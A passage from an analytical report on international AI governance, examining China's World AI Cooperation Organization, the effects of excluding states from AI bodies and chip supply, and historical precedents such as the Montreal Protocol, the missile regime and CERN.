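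Whether a stricter rule does more good depends on how many developers it covers. Suppose a strict rule covers 60% of the world's developers and prevents 80% of the harm they would cause. It prevents 48% of all harm. A weak rule that covers everybody and prevents 40% of the harm does slightly worse. But if a rival organisation draws away a fifth of the developers under the strict rule, that rule covers only 48% of developers and prevents about 38% of all harm, so the weak rule does better.

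### WAICO from proposal to treaty

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2025, along with a 13-point plan for governing AI. President Xi Jinping promoted the idea at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders that autumn. No country publicly committed to joining until the signing ceremony on 16 July 2026, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). Ten African and twelve Asian states signed, as did Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. Later signatories included Brunei, Georgia and Togo, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives Signing the* (Fudan University, 2026).

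China was the first to ratify the agreement, on 6 November, and Russia's government accepted it later that month. The agreement needs only three ratifications to take effect. The Russian site Klerk gives 26 November as the agreement's starting date, but a Russian decree accepting the agreement took effect that day, so the date may apply only to Russia.

Magliveras, a professor of international law, goes through the agreement article by article (2026). WAICO deals only with civilian AI. Its functions are to match members that need technology with members that can supply it, help countries build capacity, coordinate national strategies, governance rules and technical standards, support joint research and open-source software, and work with the UN and other organisations. None of these functions lets WAICO inspect a developer or stop the release of a model. Magliveras thinks it could still adopt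 binding principles, which might influence discussions at the UN.

A Council of all members decides by consensus. If that fails, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, provided that two-thirds of all members attend. If all 38 signatories ratify and the minimum of 26 attend, 18 members could adopt a standard that the other 20 dislike, assuming that nobody abstains. Members pay annual contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, and the Council may also accept money from companies and individuals. Members must give at least a year's notice before leaving.

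China itself made the most concrete offers to developing countries. Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years, AI cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If only WAICO's other 37 members received the training places, each would get about 27 a year, but China offered them to developing countries generally. Some of the regional groups include states outside WAICO, such as India, which belongs to BRICS. A developing country can apparently benefit from much of this without joining WAICO. Speakers at the July forum that Tanner and colleagues summarise said WAICO was more about optics than clear commitments, and noted that China had helped other countries mainly by releasing open-weight models.

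WAICO's stated purposes, in Article 2, include addressing AI's risks together and promoting AI that is safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy. But the functions that Magliveras lists do not include testing models, reporting accidents or limiting dangerous abilities. Members may add some of these functions later. At WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, Iran proposed a department for AI ethics, and an Iranian official said some members liked the idea, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Other Iranian delegates asked for fair and affordable access to computing power and models, which would be much more expensive to provide.

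### Did exclusion lead China to found WAICO?

Some of WAICO's language is clearly a response to American restrictions. The agreement calls for a "non-discriminatory environment" for AI development, and Xi warned at the launch against stretching the idea of national security too far. Li proposed WAICO five months before the American partnership Pax Silica began, so Pax Silica can't have been the original reason for it, although Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* presents the organisation as a counterweight to that partnership.

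China's wider aims are older still. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres, speaking at the launch, called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. Xi announced that initiative in October 2023, a year before the Network first met without China and weeks before China attended the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety at Britain's invitation. The chip controls had begun a year before the initiative and may have influenced it. Guey and colleagues also cite research from 2021, before those controls, which found that China had long wanted to make the rules for AI and not just follow them.

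Guey and colleagues compared WAICO's proposed design with 14 other AI bodies and agreements. They scored each document from 0 to 1 on how much it emphasised several principles, then calculated

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

They also scored how open each body's membership is, from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a universal body. The table gives some of the scores.

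| Body or agreement | Who can take part | Orientation | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | +2.0 | 1.00 |
| China's 2023 initiative | Any state | +1.5 | 1.00 |
| BRICS statement on AI | A club | +2.0 | 0.40 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | Any state | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| The Network | States with shared values | −1.0 | 0.25 |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | States with shared values | −1.5 | 0.30 |
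| EU AI Act | A region | −2.0 | 0.33 |

Only WAICO and China's 2023 initiative combine universal membership with a strong emphasis on sovereignty and development. If WAICO were meant to replace the Network, it would be expected to resemble it more closely. China's evaluation bodies are closer to a substitute for the Network.

The scores warrant some caution. Four of the paper's five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, three of them in the same department. They scored WAICO in June 2026 from China's announcements, which are naturally broader than the negotiated laws used for comparison. The formula also subtracts the safety score from the development score, so a body that pursued both equally would look neutral.

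On this evidence, China would probably have founded something like WAICO even as a member of the Network. Exclusion probably matters more for WAICO's appeal to other countries. Many of its founders had no seat in the Network or Pax Silica either, and China offered them a seat in WAICO without asking about their political systems. China has sought Western members too. In October 2026 it invited the European Commission to join, according to a Brussels news outlet quoted by Zerkalo.az.

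### Members of both camps

Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the Network, and Kazakhstan to both WAICO and Pax Silica. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, travelled to Shanghai for WAICO's launch and said the organisation could become a leading institution for shaping AI worldwide.

States can currently join rival organisations with few drawbacks. The Pax Silica declaration is not binding, the Network's guidance is voluntary, and WAICO has barely started work. Kenya and Kazakhstan can take training places from one side and investment from the other. They would face a harder choice if the two sides adopted incompatible technical standards, or if Pax Silica required its members to keep Chinese equipment out of data centres. Speakers at the July forum thought the United States and China might split over standards for AI agents.

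Until then, these states limit the damage that exclusion does to common rules. Kenyan officials hear the Network's discussions and could propose its testing methods in WAICO's Council, where China has no veto if consensus fails. But Kenya has only one vote in 38 and little experience of testing frontier models, so it could propose a shared standard more easily than get one adopted.

### The NeurIPS dispute of March 2026

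In March 2026 an American sanctions policy nearly split one of the largest AI research conferences. NeurIPS, run by an American foundation, announced that it could not provide services such as peer review to institutions under US sanctions. It directed authors to a government search tool that covers many more lists than the conference had to follow, including some that name large Chinese technology companies and universities. Researchers at those institutions appeared to have lost the right to submit papers.

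The China Computer Federation called on Chinese researchers to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS and to stop reviewing for it. The China Association for Science and Technology, a larger body with close ties to the government, said it would stop paying for scholars to attend and spend the money on other conferences. It also said it would not count NeurIPS 2026 papers when judging funding applications.

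Within days, the NeurIPS organisers apologised, blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers and limited the rule to a much shorter list of people and organisations with which Americans may not do business. That removed the reason for the Federation's boycott, but the Association did not restore travel money or credit for 2026 papers when the rule changed.

The Chinese societies had unusual influence over NeurIPS because Chinese researchers write a large share of its papers and review many of the others. A group from a small country could not have threatened the conference in the same way. The dispute also shows that exclusion can go further than a government intended. No American official had ordered the conference to turn these authors away, just as Congress had not required NASA to bar Chinese astronomers from its 2013 meeting.

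### Huawei and technical standards

American companies had already suffered from this kind of caution in telecommunications. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, so American firms needed a licence to give it controlled technology. Huawei's engineers sat on the committees that write standards for mobile networks, Wi-Fi and other equipment. An American engineer who explained a design at a committee meeting might therefore have been exporting technology illegally.

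Lawyers could not say with confidence which discussions were safe, and some American companies told their engineers to say less or stay away. Huawei's engineers kept attending, so a measure meant to weaken Huawei left it with fewer American competitors in the meetings that decide how different companies' equipment works together. Companies care about these decisions because they can earn royalties on patents that a standard requires and can build products more cheaply around a technology they already know.

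The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society that publishes journals and standards, barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers in late May 2019. The China Computer Federation suspended its ties with one of IEEE's societies in protest. IEEE lifted the ban within a week, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules.

The wider problem lasted for 13 months, until the Commerce Department let American companies share certain technology with Huawei without a licence in June 2020 to develop standards. In 2022 the department extended the exception to all companies on the Entity List and to more kinds of technology. American developers should therefore be able to discuss many AI standards with Zhipu, which the department added to the list in 2025.

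It is hard to tell whether any standard turned out differently because Americans were absent. Committees take years to finish a standard, and American firms never withdrew completely. The rule change is still good evidence of harm, because the US government made an exception to its blacklisting of Huawei to bring American companies back into standards committees.

### China and the missile regime

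An excluded state may also copy rules it did not help write. In 1987 the G7 countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime, whose members restrict exports of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, and of the parts and machinery for making them. China, which was not a member, promised the United States in 1992 to follow the regime's guidelines, and the United States lifted sanctions in return. The United States imposed sanctions again in 1993 after concluding that China had sent missile equipment to Pakistan, and China renewed its promise the next year. In 2002 China issued its own export regulations, whose list of controlled goods closely followed the regime's.

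China applied to join the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2004. Members decide by consensus, and they did not admit China, because the United States and others doubted that it enforced its export controls on its own companies. They also had reason to be careful because a new member could have blocked later decisions. India joined in 2016, but China remains outside.

China kept its regulations after this rejection and later passed a broader export control law. But the United States has sanctioned Chinese companies for supplying missile programmes in Iran and Pakistan both before 2004 and since, so there is no sign that the rejection changed China's behaviour much. Membership might not have changed it much either. Russia joined in 1995, and three years later the United States penalised Russian institutes for helping Iran's missile programme.

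Excluding China from the Missile Technology Control Regime did cause practical problems. Members tell one another when they refuse a sale, so that a rejected buyer can't simply try the next country, but China does not receive these notices and has no duty to act on them. It also sold armed drones to several Middle Eastern countries while the United States held back because of the regime. China's main export models carried less than 500 kilograms, so they stayed outside the strictest category. Even so, competition from China was part of the reason the United States loosened its interpretation of the rules for slower drones in 2020.

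The case suggests that an outsider will adopt rules when it gets something in return, as China did when sanctions ended. It is less likely to spend money and political effort enforcing them against its own firms.

### CERN and Dubna

Rival organisations can also work together. Western European governments founded the particle physics laboratory CERN in 1954 without the Soviet Union. In 1956 the Soviet Union, China and nine other socialist states set up the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, near Moscow. CERN was an obvious model, but Soviet physicists had run a large accelerator at Dubna since 1949, so the new institute did not have to replace a facility its members had been denied.

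The two laboratories soon began exchanging scientists, and from 1970 they ran joint schools for young physicists. In 1967 CERN also agreed to supply equipment for a new Soviet accelerator at Serpukhov, then the most powerful in the world, in return for the right to run experiments there. Cooperation was easier than it would be between AI developers because CERN did no military work and published its results. Each side also had something the other wanted. If the Soviet Union had built nothing of its own, Western physicists would have had less reason to deal with it.

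After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, CERN suspended the observer status of Russia and the Dubna institute. It let its cooperation agreement with Russia expire on 30 November 2024, which ended the work of several hundred scientists from Russian institutions. CERN also had to find other funding and suppliers for parts Russia had promised for an upgrade of its main accelerator. But it kept its agreement with Dubna over Ukraine's objections, arguing that the institute is an international organisation and not part of the Russian state. Several European countries, including Poland and the Czech Republic, had by then withdrawn from the institute, which made that argument harder to defend.

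The Network and WAICO could start by cooperating on something as modest as the joint schools, such as training courses on testing or a comparison of results on the same open-weight model. The American and Chinese governments also announced a direct dialogue on AI on 26 September 2026, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*. If that dialogue broke down, a link between the two organisations might survive, because Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya would have their own reasons to maintain the link.

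## Exclusion as pressure to join

China promised to follow the Missile Technology Control Regime's guidelines in 1992 because the United States lifted sanctions in return. Supporters of exclusion can argue that AI institutions should bargain the same way. An institution would withhold something an outsider wants, state the conditions for getting it, and admit the outsider once it meets them.

### How a club changes an outsider's choice

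Economists call such an arrangement a club. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, uses the idea to explain how countries could agree to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Every country benefits from other countries' cuts whether or not it makes its own, so each is tempted to leave the work to the rest. In a simple version of the model, agreements without penalties hold together with only two or three members. Nordhaus's club therefore charges a small tariff on everything its members import from non-members. An outsider joins if

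L > K

where L is what it loses by staying out and K is the net cost of following the club's rules.

In one example, the other high-income countries have agreed on a carbon price of $25 a ton, and the United States is deciding whether to join them. The table gives the effect on the United States in billions of dollars a year.

| Tariff on non-members | If it joins | If it stays out | Gain from joining |
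|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

K, the amount the United States would lose by joining a club without tariffs, is 8.2. L is 52.3, the sum of the harm that members' tariffs do to an outsider (15.6) and what the United States would gain as a member by charging the tariff on the countries still outside (36.7).

Most of the pressure in this example therefore comes from a penalty that makes members richer. Nordhaus points out that many other sanctions hurt the countries that impose them. Refusing to sell chips is one of these because the seller loses customers, so members of a chip club would be more tempted to sell to outsiders. Nordhaus also assumes that outsiders don't retaliate, and proposes changing trade law to forbid retaliation. China could retaliate against a chip club by restricting rare earths.

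Stricter rules can also achieve less. When Nordhaus raises the required carbon price from $50 to $100 a ton, so many countries prefer to pay a medium-sized tariff that the global average carbon price falls. These results come from a model, but two treaties have included similar measures.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and aerosols. *Article 4*, published by the UN Environment Programme, gives the rules on trade with non-members. Members had to stop buying the main CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop selling to them in 1993. The treaty also provided for a ban on non-members' products containing CFCs and required members to consider restricting products made with CFCs but not containing them.

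The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) calls South Korea perhaps the most important example of a country that joined under this pressure. South Korea could probably have become self-sufficient in the controlled chemicals, since its production rose from 36% of its consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990. But its electronics factories used CFCs as solvents, and a possible restriction on products made with CFCs threatened its electronics exports, which were worth $13.5 billion in 1989. This threat helped bring South Korea into the protocol in 1992. A year later, the members decided not to impose the restriction because detecting traces of the chemicals would have cost too much.

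Despite the trade rules, India and China refused to join without money to pay for the change. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund, with $160 million for its first three years and another $80 million to cover India and China. Developing countries also had ten extra years to comply. Few of them apart from Mexico had joined before the 1990 agreement, but membership grew quickly afterward. By 1997 there were 163 members, and the 24 countries still outside had a combined population of only about 120 million.

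The OECD concludes that nobody can separate the effects of the trade rules and the money. The two probably worked together, since each country that joined for the money left the remaining outsiders with fewer trading partners. This fits poorly with Nordhaus's model, which excludes payments between members because countries might keep forming new majorities to demand a larger share.

A later amendment suggests that the trade rules were weaker on their own. It added more chemicals to the treaty, and from August 1993 countries that had accepted it could not trade those chemicals with countries that had not. Four years later, 47 of the treaty's 163 members still had not accepted it, though for some the reason may have been that they used little of these chemicals or that their parliaments were slow.

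The treaty also lets a non-member avoid the trade restrictions without joining if it submits data and a meeting of the members finds that it complies. The limits on exporting technology and on subsidising such exports exempt equipment for recycling or destroying the chemicals and for developing alternatives. Members could therefore put pressure on outsiders without withholding the means to reduce the damage. An AI club could similarly continue to share methods for preventing accidents with those it excludes.

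### The chemical weapons treaty and Taiwan

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, bans chemical weapons and provides for inspections of chemical plants. It sorts dangerous chemicals into three schedules. Members may not send non-members anything on Schedule 1, which mostly lists weapons agents. The ban has also covered the 14 chemicals on Schedule 2 since 29 April 2000. Members considered extending it to Schedule 3, which covers chemicals that industry uses in large amounts, but the US Commerce Department's export bureau (BIS) still lists a milder rule, under which exporters need a certificate stating how the buyer will use the chemicals.

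The prospect of these restrictions helped persuade the United States to join the treaty. American chemical companies urged the Senate to approve it and warned that they could lose about $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out. The Senate approved the treaty five days before it took effect. Senators also had security reasons to vote for it.

The restrictions have had less influence on governments that might want the weapons. Egypt and North Korea never signed, and Israel signed but has not ratified. Syria joined in 2013, after a nerve gas attack near Damascus led the United States to threaten military strikes. More than 190 states are now members, but most had no chemical weapons to give up, so joining required little of them.

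Taiwan could not join the treaty because the United Nations, which handles applications, treats it as part of China. In December 1998 Taiwan's defence ministry said that Taiwan would follow the treaty's rules anyway, according to FAS's *Chemical Weapons*. The ban on Schedule 2 sales still applied to Taiwan. Chou and Liu, in *Controls on Trade in Chemicals*, a law firm's newsletter, expected the ban to affect Taiwanese makers of plastics, medicines, textiles, dyes and farm chemicals.

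The ban on exports to non-members benefited China, which objected to Taiwan's admission, by making Taiwan more dependent on Chinese chemicals. China called its shipments to Taiwan "internal transfers", which the ban did not cover. According to WikiLeaks' *cable 07TAIPEI550* (2007), a leaked American diplomatic report, China had become Taiwan's only acknowledged source of Schedule 2 chemicals. It also supplied about half of Taiwan's Schedule 3 imports, partly because it required less paperwork than other members did.

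Exclusion also left other countries unable to settle their doubts about Taiwan. WikiLeaks' *cable 06TAIPEI1001* (2006) records a Japanese official saying that Japan had refused to support Taiwan's participation because it suspected Taiwan of developing chemical weapons. Taiwan denied having such a programme, but the treaty's inspectors could not go there to check. Nuclear inspectors had access under Taiwan's separate agreement with the United States and the IAEA.

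### When pressure works

The basic inequality can be extended to cover what went wrong for Taiwan and what happens when an outsider finds a substitute. Suppose that the withheld benefit is worth V, that the outsider can replace a share s of it elsewhere, and that it thinks members will keep their promise to admit it with probability a. Complying is worthwhile if

a(1 − s)V > K

Suppose V is 100, K is 40 and s is 0.2. If a is 0.8, the left side is 64, which exceeds K, so the outsider complies. If the outsider has little faith in the promise and a falls to 0.4, the left side falls to 32 and the outsider stays out. For Taiwan, a was zero, so no penalty could have brought it in.

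Exclusion therefore works as pressure only if the outsider can meet the entry terms without giving up too much and believes it will be admitted if it does. Britain regained American nuclear cooperation in 1958 by meeting a condition that Congress had written into law, but the Soviet Union had no such way to qualify. Few governments would agree to change their country's political system for any amount of computing power.

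The benefit must also be hard to replace, and members must keep withholding it. Both conditions affect s, because an outsider gains as much from a member that secretly sells to it as from its own factory. Members can withhold the benefit more easily if few of them supply it. Belfield notes that the companies controlling many steps of chip production are in five places: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

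The Emirati AI company G42's response to American chip rules fits these conditions. In October 2023 the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips going to the United Arab Emirates. That December G42 said it was removing Chinese hardware to keep its American partners. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 the following April, and in November 2025 the US government allowed it to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. The Emirates had no chip industry of their own, and replacing some equipment was a small sacrifice. However, the terms concerned security and links with China more than the safety of AI models.

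### Why the pressure fades

Suppose the outsider in the example learns to replace another tenth of the benefit each year. The left side of the inequality would fall from 64 to 40 over three years, and the outsider would then no longer gain by complying. If members spent those years arguing about entry terms, they would lose the chance to use exclusion to pressure the outsider to join.

Belfield argues that chips keep their value as an incentive because new generations appear too quickly for buyers to stockpile them. If V grew by 10% a year in the example, the left side would still be about 53 after three years. The incentive holds only while members' chips improve fast enough to make up for the outsider's progress. Substitution also creates interests that better chips don't remove. An outsider's new chipmakers want protection from imports, and its government doesn't want the factories it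 paid for to sit idle. Beijing's limits on buying Nvidia's H200 suggest that China has reached this stage with some chips, though it still wants the machinery and memory that its own industry lacks.

A treaty that pressures states to join by withholding chips may later need to give members other reasons to stay, such as a share of the profits or a rival's acceptance of the same inspections.

### Whom the AI proposals would admit

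"CERN for AI" refers to several plans for countries to jointly fund large computing centres. Sastry and colleagues list a joint project among the ways governments could direct computing power, but they disagree among themselves about which options are desirable. The CERN name suggests wide membership. CERN, the International Space Station and the fusion project ITER all brought geopolitical rivals together, and ITER's members include China, Russia and the United States.

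Belfield thinks that AI has too many military uses for this model and prefers a project led by the United States with its democratic allies and the main Western companies. His closest comparison is the F-35 fighter program, whose partner countries pay different amounts and receive different levels of access. The American government would make the final decisions, but allies that disliked those decisions could leave. The project would start with one computing cluster that the members buy together. If that went well, chipmakers might eventually sell their newest chips only to the project, and private developers would have to work within it to stay at the frontier.

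MacAskill and Hadshar suggested in 2025 that an AI project could copy Intelsat, the satellite communications organisation that the United States and other mostly Western countries founded in 1964. Intelsat gave members votes in proportion to their investment, so the United States began with about 61%. Other countries could join on the same terms, and China did in 1977. The Soviet Union, which would have had very few votes because it made few international calls, stayed out for decades and set up its own organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. A rival may likewise refuse to join an AI project that is open to it if the voting rules leave it with no influence.

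Under two other proposals, countries would set conditions for access without building anything jointly. In O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), the United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe AI and use export controls to stop non-members from undercutting them. Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international body certify countries that regulate civilian AI properly. Certified countries would refuse to sell chips to uncertified countries or to buy products that relied on uncertified AI.

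| Proposal | What outsiders would lose | Who could join | Could China join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN for AI | Shared computing power and research | It depends on the plan | Yes, if the project followed ITER |
| Belfield's allied project | The newest chips and models | The United States, its allies and Western companies | No |
| Intelsat-style project | The project's models and a vote | States that accept its terms and invest | Possibly, with few votes |
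| Chips for Peace | Chips | At first, the United States and its allies | Unlikely at first |
| Certification of countries | Chips and export markets | Any country that meets the standard | Yes, in principle |

Certification comes closest to Nordhaus's club because it depends on a country's rules rather than its alliances. It would also threaten China's exports, which are harder for China to replace than some chips. But a customs officer can't tell by inspecting a car whether engineers used an uncertified model to design it. The same difficulty in detecting how a product was made stopped the Montreal Protocol's members from restricting products made with CFCs.

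### The argument over leaving China out

Belfield would keep China out of the allied project mainly because Chinese participants might steal its models or methods. He also expects the allies' large lead to make the project safer, since it would have time to test its systems without fear of being overtaken. He accepts that China could feel threatened by the project and might respond with sanctions, sabotage or even military threats. To reduce that danger, the project could show China edited versions of its risk assessments and let it monitor large training runs. He also argues that China would have less reason to fear a surprise attack from a project with many partners, because the American government would struggle to persuade them all in secret.

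One reply is that the lead may be too short to allow much caution, since a fivefold shortage of computing power might put China only about 11 months behind. Scher and colleagues include China in their draft treaty for this reason.

Another reply is that the risk of theft justifies keeping Chinese engineers out of a shared data centre, but not keeping China out of an agreement on rules. Belfield partly accepts this distinction. He argues that his plan for conditional chip exports, unlike the current controls, would give China a way to regain access if others could verify its assurances.

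That offer conflicts with his allied project, which is meant to keep America's adversaries away from the frontier. If China met the safety conditions and received the best chips, it could compete at the frontier, so members would have a strong reason to find fault with its compliance, and China would expect them to. In the inequality, a would be low even if the written conditions were fair. Members could make the offer more believable by letting a body that included neutral states decide whether China had complied, or by releasing chips in stages as China met each condition.

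### Whether current American policy offers China a way in

The American chip controls set conditions for some sales but not for lifting the controls. A Chinese company can apply to buy H200s if it accepts limits on quantity and military use, among other conditions. It has no similar option for Nvidia's best chips. No published rule would let China buy them in return for testing its models, reporting accidents or opening its data centres to inspectors.

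A narrower American rule did set specific terms that were easy to meet, and China met them and was quickly rewarded. In October 2022 the Commerce Department gave foreign governments 60 days to let its officials check how local companies were using American goods. Companies it could not check would go on a watch list and, after another 60 days, could go on the Entity List. China's commerce ministry, which had often delayed such checks, began to allow more of them. By December the department had taken about 25 Chinese organisations off the watch list.

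Washington has also traded chip access for concessions unrelated to AI safety. When it allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a deal on Chinese rare-earth magnets. China learned from this that the controls were negotiable and that it could win relief by restricting its own exports.

The Network doesn't offer China clear terms for joining either. Better testing would do little to satisfy the American aim of countering authoritarian influence, and membership would be a weak reward because most of the Network's guidance is public.

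The chip controls and the Network's membership therefore deny China access without putting much pressure on it to accept common AI rules. This policy is coherent if the aim is only to keep a lead, but it gives Chinese developers little reason to expect a reward for good conduct. Zhipu, for example, was added to the Entity List even though it had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.
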